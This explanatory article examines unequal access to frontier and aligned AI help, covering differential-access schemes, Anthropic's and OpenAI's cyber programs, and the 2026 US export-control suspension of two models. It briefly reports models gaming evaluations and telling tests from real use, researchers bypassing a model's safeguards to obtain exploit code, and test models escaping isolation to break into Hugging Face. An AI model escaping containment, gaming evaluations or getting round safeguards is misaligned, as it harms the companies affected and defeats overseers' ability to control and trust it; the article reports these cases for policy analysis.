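# Unequal access to help from aligned AI among states, firms and defenders

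## What is meant by unequal access to aligned AI help?

Unequal access to aligned AI help means that some states, companies and organizations can use AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, while others facing the same dangers get such systems later, in a weaker form, or not at all. The subject is part of AI safety and AI governance, two fields that study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how developers and governments might prevent it. Much of the work in both fields concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want from it. Unequal access affects whether solving that problem would lead to a good outcome, and for whom.

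The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system can therefore serve its developer faithfully and still be of little use to a foreign ministry. Aligned AI in the strong sense is a system that reliably does what its legitimate users and overseers intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. AI help is the work such a system does for someone, such as finding software flaws, analyzing a policy, checking compliance with a treaty or advising a negotiator. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier developer's home state is the country whose law governs it, at present chiefly the United States or China.

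### The argument that aligned AI secures the rest

In its boldest form, the argument is that either alignment fails and humanity loses power permanently, or alignment succeeds and people use the AI to solve all their other problems. Defences of this view are harder to find than descriptions of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), report that it is common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, but they reject it. They argue that some of the other problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as an agreement to share power, work only if people start early. This is presumably because a party that has already pulled ahead has little reason to sign such an agreement.

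The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more careful case in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He starts from three capacities he calls security factors: the ability to build more capable AI safely, the ability to judge how dangerous a given step would be, and the ability to hold back when it is too dangerous. He expects AI systems to do a growing share of the work of improving AI. If safety work cannot draw on comparable labor, he argues, capabilities will probably outgrow anyone's ability to control them, at least if the problem is fairly hard and nobody slows down. He therefore thinks people should use AI labor to improve the three factors. The best time to do this is a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are able enough to improve the factors radically but, given the precautions around them, cannot yet disempower humanity.

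Carlsmith lists uses well beyond alignment research. AI systems might prove large amounts of code secure, watch for other AI systems acting without authorization, speed up work on vaccines and disease surveillance, find deals that rivals had missed, and design ways for each side to verify the other's promises. He does not think these systems must be fully aligned first, because containment provides some of the safety in the sweet spot. He takes three objections most seriously: people may be unable to tell an AI system's good work from its bad, the system may sabotage safety work in particular, and a system capable enough to help may be capable enough to take over. He also briefly raises the concern that the relevant actors will not invest enough.

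*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a similar list with more attention to timing. It covers tools for forecasting and fact-checking, for coordination (automated negotiators, or AI arms inspectors that would not leak what they saw), and for countering particular risks such as new pathogens. Developing one of these tools a few months sooner could matter a great deal if the protective capability then arrives before the dangerous one.

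In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for building technology faster while favoring whatever helps people protect themselves without giving a central authority more power. Because he distrusts concentrated power, he wants this technology to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". AI is one of several means to this end, alongside clean indoor air, open-source vaccines and cryptography.

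### Help for whom?

The hopeful argument has two premises. The first is that a good outcome needs several conditions besides alignment, including secure software, protection against pandemics, competent institutions and agreement between rival powers. The second is that AI labor can raise the odds of each one. The conclusion is that aligned AI raises the odds of them all.

AI labor makes a condition more likely only if the labor, or what it produces, reaches the actors on whom that condition depends. Secure software, for example, depends on the people who maintain it and the people who install it, and a treaty depends on every state whose refusal would wreck it. Alignment does not by itself ensure that AI help reaches these actors.

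A commenter raised much the same point about Carlsmith's simple model, which follows a single actor, with one line for how capable its AI systems are and another for how capable a system it can handle safely. The commenter objected that different actors have different lines and that humanity's survival depends on everybody's. Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay of his had acknowledged the importance of multiple actors and that he had chosen simplicity over completeness. That is a reasonable choice for a toy model, but it leaves out distribution across actors.

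Buterin makes the premise explicit in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which criticizes a scenario where a superhuman AI wipes out humanity in 2030 while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. His example is a superhuman bug finder. If only attackers have it, they will find many vulnerabilities, which are software flaws they can use in an attack. If everybody has it, developers will run it on their own code and fix the flaws before release. Who has the tool therefore changes the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about the long run than most cybersecurity experts, and Bengio and colleagues warn that tools for finding vulnerabilities can shift the balance unpredictably. But the premise doesn't depend on his optimism, because even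 if attackers keep an edge, it should be larger where only they have the tool.

How far the help has to spread varies by condition, so the premise does not require everyone to have every kind of help. For airborne disease, Buterin imagines better air cutting transmission fourfold, prompt notice of infection cutting it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system adding a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18, within his range of ten to twenty, but a city would get that protection only if its buildings had the filters and its residents had the tests. For defense against AI-driven persuasion, he accepts that on a short timeline it would be enough for the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions to have good tools.

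The leaders could do some of the defending for everyone else. A developer can run its best model over widely used free software and publish the patches, which makes even people who have never used the model safer. But a patch protects only those who install it, and a government would be unwise to take negotiating advice from a model that the other side controls. Depending on the leaders is also risky. Buterin objects that a world relying on one dominant AI has no countermeasures if that AI turns out to be misaligned, and Forethought notes that coordination tools could let small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. MacAskill and Moorhouse want frontier AI to remain available to many parties, both within and across countries, partly to prevent that kind of concentration of power.

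### An illustration with four conditions

Suppose that alignment has succeeded, but a good outcome still requires secure software, protection against pandemics, competent institutions and an international agreement. For illustration, assume that each has a 0.7 chance of holding and that they are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24.

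If AI help raises the chance of every condition to 0.9, the joint chance becomes 0.66. If the help stays with the leading developers and their home states and raises the chance of only two conditions, the joint chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.40. Raising the chance of only half the conditions thus yields a little over a third of the possible gain.

That calculation holds the other two conditions constant, but they could become less likely to hold, for instance if attackers obtain tools that most defenders lack. If the chance of each fell from 0.7 to about 0.54, the joint chance would return to 0.24, cancelling the gain from the help.

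The weakest assumption here is that the conditions are independent. The home state's government may decide which foreign agencies can use a frontier model, pay for public cyber defense and negotiate the treaty. Several conditions are therefore likely to hold together if that government is competent and to fail together if it is reckless. It can also favor one condition at the expense of another, by keeping the best tools to protect its own networks and thereby damaging the negotiations. The table compares the joint probability under independence with the lowest and highest values that the separate probabilities allow.

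| Conditions raised to 0.9 | Independent | Succeed and fail together as far as possible | Failures overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| All four | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The chance that all four conditions hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. If the conditions tend to hold or fail together, that chance is much higher than if they were independent, but help with only two of them adds nothing because the other two still limit it to 0.70. If failures rarely overlap, things can go wrong in more separate ways, and partial help does improve the overall chance.

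The arithmetic also treats every condition as necessary, which may be too harsh. Buterin argues that defenses need not be perfect, since a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter a powerful AI from trying. Strong defenses might then make up for a weak treaty. In general, a gap in one condition matters less the more the others can compensate for it.

### Six meanings of access

An organization may have access to AI help in one sense and lack it in another, and the remedy depends on which kind of access it lacks.

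The most obvious barrier is permission. Under restricted access, a developer releases a model only to users that it or a government has approved. A hospital network with money and a good security team still cannot use the model if it is in a country that the approval process does not cover.

Access also depends on price and computing capacity, because serious work costs much more than a single query. Carlsmith notes that getting useful safety work from frontier systems may take a lot of computing power. A volunteer who maintains a free software library might have an account with the AI developer but be able to pay for only one pass over the code, when a thorough search takes hundreds.

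Access also depends on the skill to use the tool. A town's water utility might receive a list of forty suspected vulnerabilities but have nobody on staff who can tell the real ones from the false alarms, or test a patch without stopping the pumps. Skill here includes an organization's procedures as well as its people. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, point to bureaucracy that makes advanced AI tools needlessly hard to use in government. Use of AI of any kind is already very uneven. Bengio and colleagues put it at over half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. However, those figures count ordinary users, so they are weak evidence of how well a ministry or a security team can work with a model.

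Timing matters because some help loses its value with delay. A foreign ministry that gets an AI adviser a year after its counterpart may find the treaty already signed on the other side's terms. A laggard is a state or organization that gets or adopts capabilities well after the leaders. Delay can also protect defenders. The adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, and it gives defenders a chance to prepare if they get the capability before attackers do. Differential access means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

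Two users may also have different versions of a model under the same name. A bank's security team might use the public version, which finds suspicious code but refuses to demonstrate an attack on it. A firm with the full version can demonstrate the attack, show its software supplier that the flaw is real and get the patch sooner.

Access is secure against withdrawal if a user who has it today can count on still having it next year. Suppose that a government builds its system for checking export licenses on a foreign company's model, and the company's home state then orders the service to stop. The government had every other kind of access, but its system no longer runs. An open-weight model offers some protection. Its weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training, are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy, and the developer cannot switch that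 copy off. The user still needs the hardware and staff to run it, and the open model may be weaker than the one it replaces.

### Why today's models are evidence at all

Nobody has shown that the models of 2026 are aligned in the strong sense. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. How companies and governments shared these models therefore does not show whether aligned AI is achievable.

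Several pressures affect who gets access to a powerful AI capability that few possess. Computing capacity is scarce, developers want revenue and fear misuse, and governments worry about rivals. Alignment would remove none of these pressures. Even an aligned system could struggle to tell a legitimate security tester from an intruder with a plausible story, because both may ask for the same thing, so developers would still have reason to vet users.

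Proof of alignment would still change some decisions. Part of the present caution comes from doubts about the models themselves, and a developer that trusted its system might share it more freely. But a government would have more reason to keep a system from rivals if it could reliably defend the country's networks without supervision. Which effect would be larger is unclear. The order in which actors get help seems more likely to carry over to aligned systems than the length of the delays between them.

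## How do developers choose who gets their strongest models?

Developers mostly decide who may use their frontier models. A government can override them, as the US government did when it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But in 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of their access rules themselves. Their most elaborate rules concern cybersecurity. Finding vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a developer that wants to help only defenders has to decide who counts as one.

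### Promote, manage or deny

Differential access comes in degrees. Under the most open approach, "promote access", the developer makes a capability widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, with early access, subsidies or even open weights. Under "manage access", it vets its users and gives the more trusted ones more of the capability. Under "deny by default", it gives access only to a few defenders, or in the extreme case only to its own staff and governments. Even then, it is supposed to look for ways to share the benefit, for instance by running simulated attacks on other organizations' systems on their behalf while keeping the model to itself.

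To place a model on this scale, the developer first rates what it can do. AISI, the UK government body that tests frontier models, has a suitable rating system that runs from 0 (no cyber skill) through 3 (a practitioner with three to ten years' experience) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The developer rates the model separately in areas such as reconnaissance, writing malicious software and finding flaws, and uses the highest score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. The score also has to allow for what customers could add, because further training or extra software can cheaply raise a model's abilities. Safeguards can lower the score. The final score is a stand-in for the real risk, which is harder to estimate because it also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders would adopt the model.

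The developer then rates defenders by maturity (how well an organization can use the model and guard it) and criticality (how many others suffer if someone breaks in). The maker of a major operating system rates high on both and gets nearly all of the model's capabilities. A small security firm might get a version that will demonstrate an attack but will not plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the version with full safeguards. A town's water utility badly needs protection but cannot safely hold a less restricted version. The usual answer is to favor the suppliers and security firms whose work protects the utility.

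Advocates of differential access concede that it has drawbacks. Vetting is slow, and making fine distinctions between users may require technical controls that nobody has built yet. Approved defenders become targets for anyone who wants to steal their access. Tight restriction can also create an "offensive overhang", in which a hostile state builds or steals a strong model and then faces defenders who have never worked with anything like it. Tiered access may also widen the gap between rich and poor organizations. This seems hard to avoid, because the qualifications for access, such as skilled staff and good internal controls, depend largely on money.

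### Anthropic's selected partners

The scheme dates from 2025. In early April 2026, Anthropic used something close to the scheme's strictest form for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to participants in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and puts the number of other participants at over 40. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations, based in more than 15 countries, which brought the total to about 200 from roughly 50 initial partners.

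Anthropic chose its partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group added organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had hardly covered. Many of the new partners are vendors whose code other organizations and governments run. Each new partner must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model, but the announcement does not specify them.

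Partners pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. If one search reads a company's ten million tokens of code and writes a million tokens of analysis, it costs $375, and repeating it 500 times costs $187,500. A bank could easily afford that, but few volunteer projects could. Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which would be up to $500,000 each if divided evenly among 200 partners. It has also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

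Anthropic does not claim that this is enough. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and its two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic says it is holding back a general release because nobody has safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow defensive work. Until it has them, it offers everyone else a code-scanning product that runs on its public models. It also plans to expand a verification program that would give many more organizations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. Anthropic therefore comes close to denying access to its strongest model by default while promoting its weaker ones.

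### OpenAI's tiers and identity checks

OpenAI argued for wider access in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from the same month as Glasswing's launch. It objected to confining such models to a very small number of approved partners, arguing that criminals will use whatever tools they can get in the meantime. The plan names no competitor, but a direct rival had just adopted the approach OpenAI was criticizing.

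OpenAI started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, it set out to extend the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals could join by verifying their identity online, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Existing models refused fewer requests from approved users. Users willing to provide further proof that they were defenders could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less and can examine a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI wants to base these decisions on objective criteria and, over time, to apply them through automated checks, because it does not think a company should decide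 centrally who gets to defend themselves.

In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, its broader cyber defense program. According to CyberScoop, it had three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5 for general work, the same model with trusted access for security professionals, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work under controlled conditions. In August OpenAI replaced the two upper levels with tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

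The tiers differ in which of two barriers they remove. One is separate software that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones, sometimes including legitimate defensive work. The other is the model's own training, which leads it to refuse some requests even without the screen. Blue removes the screen. Red provides a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. The table's last column gives the share of advanced requests that each version completed in OpenAI's internal test. These requests included chaining several flaws into one attack and getting around a login.

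| Access | Model | Security work it is meant for | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol with screening | Whatever passes the screen | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without screening | Reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Demonstrating attacks, authorized testing of defenses | 95.0% |

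On these requests, a Blue user is hardly better off than a member of the public. Blue can still be useful, because OpenAI built the test from work that it reserves for Red, and most security teams mostly do other work. The test also measures whether a model answers, not how good the answer is. In another OpenAI evaluation, of how well models find and report vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better in one test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol did better in the standard version of a harder one. This suggests that a good part of Red's advantage comes from having more requests answered rather than from a more skilled model.

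The checks have become stricter. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government identity document, customer checks like those banks run, and signals such as the health of the user's device. Since September 1, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key, and those who do not are returned to the standard level. Members are also subject to monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. OpenAI may also restrict its more permissive models where it keeps no record of what users do with them. This is understandable for a company trying to catch misuse, but it could shut out a hospital or ministry whose confidentiality rules forbid outside companies from storing its data.

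OpenAI does not expect every defender to pass through these checks. In its April plan, it acknowledges that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such models themselves, and proposes to reach them through security firms and government-supported programs. Under the partner arrangement in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), an approved firm may use the models on a customer's systems, but access stays with the firm. The customer needs no expertise of its own, but it does need a partner willing to take it on at a price it can afford.

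In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which the company aims to have used within six months. The program will start in the United States and then extend to partner countries. It gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, about ten times as many participants as Glasswing had in June, but this comparison overstates OpenAI's reach because its figure includes users without access to the Red models.

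OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may favor defenders. It calls on governments to invest in cyber defense and to require developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. The blueprint draws partly on OpenAI's own failure that summer, when models being tested with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Misuse by customers is therefore only part of the danger of a model with fewer restrictions, since the model may go beyond its instructions even when the customer is honest.

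### The share of large American firms

Apart from Anthropic, the named launch partners of Glasswing are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation. Ten of the eleven are large US companies, and the eleventh is a nonprofit. Anthropic's announcements don't name the other participants, so the list establishes only that large US companies made up at least a fifth of the first 50 or so partners and at least 5% of the 200.

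OpenAI's list of sixteen Daybreak partners is more international. Eight are large US-based companies (IBM, Cognizant, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Akamai, Fortinet and Cloudflare). Most of the rest are European consultancies and security firms, such as Capgemini and Sophos. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are in both companies' programs. OpenAI has also given access to some public bodies abroad, including NATO and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

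There is a good reason for the American tilt. A developer that wants each grant of access to protect as many people as possible will start with the makers of the most widely used software, and many of those are American. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a ministry in Nairobi that runs it benefits too. But this method works less well for software that matters a great deal in only one place, such as a national tax portal or the records system of a regional hospital chain. An attack on such software might never harm close to 100 million people, so its maker would rank low on a list ordered by reach, even if the people who depend on it stood to lose a lot.

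### How long everyone else waits

The developer has a model before any partner does. Companies announce when they release a model but not when their own staff began using it, so the announcements support only a minimum estimate of the developer's head start over everyone else.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a restricted release in early April. At the time of its June 2 announcement, about eight weeks later, the company was still working toward a general release of comparable abilities, so the full wait was longer than eight weeks. The wait also began before the restricted release. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws by the time Anthropic introduced it to partners, which implies substantial internal use.

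OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber differently, because the public already had the general model it was built on. After training ended, OpenAI used the new version to look for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Its researchers confirmed what the model had found and reported it to Google, which issued a fix before the August 10 announcement. OpenAI's staff therefore had access first, followed by a group of trusted customers who were given early access, and then by approved Red users. OpenAI may never release this variant to the general public, since the model's permissiveness is the reason for the restriction.

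Differences between customer tiers understate the inequality, because the developer has access to stronger models than its top-tier customers do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed a third, forthcoming model, Astra, only days earlier, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. So when Red customers received the best cyber model on offer, OpenAI was already testing one it considered more dangerous.

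Some of the delay between a model's first internal use and its release serves a safety purpose. Someone has to test the model before people outside the company use it, and OpenAI's early work on V8 protected people who had no access to the model. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was spent on testing unless developers publish the date of first internal use.

### Does restriction slow attackers more than defenders?

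The main argument for holding models back is that it gives the makers of important software time to fix its worst flaws before models this capable are widely available. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. An early general release would shorten or eliminate the time for fixes.

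Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief of the security company Aisle, criticizes restrictions on strong models but also explains the case for them. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she says the worry is less about elite state hackers, who are already capable, than about everyone below them. A strong model packs years of expertise into something a novice can use, so more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Access controls, like export controls on hardware, won't stop the most determined attackers, but they make attacks harder and delay them.

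Baloo thinks the argument fails in practice because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A security team cannot judge how urgent a flaw is without understanding how an attacker would use it. She points to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. She adds that attackers rarely have to worry about budgets and procurement rules, whereas defenders are always short of people and time. Only large companies can make up for a missing tool by hiring. She wants policymakers to ask whether the total benefit to defense exceeds the help to attackers, instead of whether a tool could help an attacker at all.

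Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that developers should offer frontier cyber abilities widely through closed models with monitoring and rapid response. He argues that equal access should favor defenders, because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before they release it. Attackers already have open-weight models that he puts only a few months behind the best closed ones, and they can strip out the safety training and add training of their own. He expects them to avoid relying on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse. He also wants stronger American open-weight models. He grants that these would give attackers more capability that no one could monitor, but he considers dependence on Chinese models the greater danger.

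Both sides expect the leaders' advantage to last months rather than years, but they disagree about how to use it. Anthropic considers a few months long enough for the most important vendors to repair the most important code. Saxe would say that 200 organizations cannot repair the world's software in that time, and that everyone else loses months of practice with tools that attackers will soon have anyway.

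Saxe's evidence that the danger is overstated is fairly weak. He observes that AI has been good at deceiving people for several years without transforming crime, and that threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's cyber agency mostly describe AI improving existing tactics. But he was writing in July 2026, when developers were still withholding their strongest models, so the absence of disaster doesn't show that withholding them was unnecessary. His claim that attackers avoid monitored models is more persuasive, but only if the monitoring works, and Anthropic's reason for delay is that it does not yet trust its safeguards to distinguish attackers from testers. An attacker who gets past the safeguards even once may find a flaw they can exploit for months.

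The critics' strong reply is that restrictions also limit people the developer has already checked. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, and the complaint continued after the new tiers were introduced. In November, OpenAI offered its next specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers. By then, some security researchers were saying that the limits on Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Withholding a model from anonymous strangers may gain time, but the benefit is much less clear when a hospital's security team has proved its identity and still can't get the model to demonstrate a flaw.

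But wider access would not help every defender. Baloo herself notes that maintainers of free software are overwhelmed by AI-generated vulnerability reports, and that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing them. If more people had better bug finders, they would presumably send more reports. Maintainers might be better off if the reports came with tested patches, but a general release does not guarantee such patches.

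Almost everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic charges its partners for Mythos Preview, and large organizations that first use it with Anthropic's credits may keep buying it. OpenAI sells the competing service and gains customers from wider access, though it has also reserved its own most permissive models for approved users. Baloo's company uses AI to find and fix software flaws, so restrictions on the best models could raise its costs or limit what it can offer. Saxe's post doesn't state an affiliation.

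## Can foreign governments count on access?

Several foreign governments and agencies used American frontier models in 2026, but none could rely on having access. The US government could stop foreigners from using a model even if its developer was willing to sell it to them. In June it did so within hours. Its later interventions were less abrupt and mostly concerned who would get a new model first.

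### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed US agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

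Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had largely decided for themselves who got access first. The order offered the US government access before any outside customer and a say in who got it next. It also required agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order made no such provision for allied governments, but it did not forbid sharing models with them, so their access depended on how US officials chose to apply it.

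### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

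When the government learned of this, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter directing it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, and it disabled both models for every customer.

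According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks claimed that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the directive took Fable 5 away from British and Japanese defenders while leaving attackers a Chinese model that could produce the same demonstration.

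Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30, the Commerce Department ended the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its domestic and international partners. In its July 1 update, Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, but it did not mention the foreign partners separately.

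Fable 5, the public version, returned to everyone at the same time, but Americans were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. A foreign cyber agency would care more about Mythos 5, because Fable 5's safeguards block much legitimate security work. The improved filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 to settle the dispute also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

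Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He thinks it may have been a response, even if a misguided or excessive one, to a real security concern. The dispute did begin with a report about safeguards, and Americans lost access too, so his reading seems more likely than a plan to punish allies. The motive would make no difference to a hospital in Lyon whose software stopped working, but it matters for predicting the next interruption. Better safeguards could prevent a shutdown that officials order out of fear of misuse, but not one meant to extract a concession in trade talks.

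### Why a ban on foreigners cut off Americans

The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. They let Commerce privately notify a single company that it needs a license for a particular item. The notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this case was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

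The ban covered foreigners in the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, giving controlled technology to someone in the United States who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, if a US company shows a controlled design to a French engineer in its Boston office, it has legally exported the design to France.

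An AI company usually knows where its users connect from and how they pay, but neither reveals citizenship. Blocking all connections from abroad would have cut off an American working in Paris and left a French engineer in Boston connected. Checking passports would have wrongly blocked French citizens with permanent residence in the United States, who are allowed to use the model. Business customers are even harder to screen, because a bank may build a model into its own software and send requests from thousands of employees through one account, so the AI company never sees who is asking.

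Even an accurate nationality check would miss some foreign users. If a service had 100 million of them, a check that caught 99.9% would still admit 100,000, and serving each one could violate export law. Anthropic had no reliable check and less than two hours to find one, so shutting off access for everyone was the only way it could be sure of complying.

It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which traditionally means handing over something like source code. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not its weights or code. The export rules also exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from them. That exclusion weakens Commerce's most likely reply,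 that a rival could copy a model by training its own on a huge number of the model's answers. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use by foreigners, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

Commerce's letter also cited a provision about military intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff who lost access, sued on June 23. Commerce dropped the requirement a week later. A ruling for Legion could limit the government's power under the present rules, but Congress could restore that power by enacting the January bill.

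HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. This would let it obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The June shutdown hurt American customers and threatened confidence in the whole US AI industry, so officials had strong reasons to settle quickly. A ban that affected only foreign customers could last much longer.

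### The White House's role in choosing recipients

Even without export controls, a government request could delay foreign access. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

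Nine days later, CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organizations could use the latest frontier models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a ChinaTechNews repost of the CNBC article). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, connects the change to a program called Gold Eagle and reports that the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The disagreement between the denial and the reports may be partly about wording. The government had already authorized the return of Mythos 5 to selected Americans and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but these two cases do not prove that every new partner needs the government's consent.

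Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that EU institutions had openly demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which only a few countries, including the UK, had at first been able to evaluate. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued before the July summit that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. Moving first is hard for allies when another government controls when they get access.

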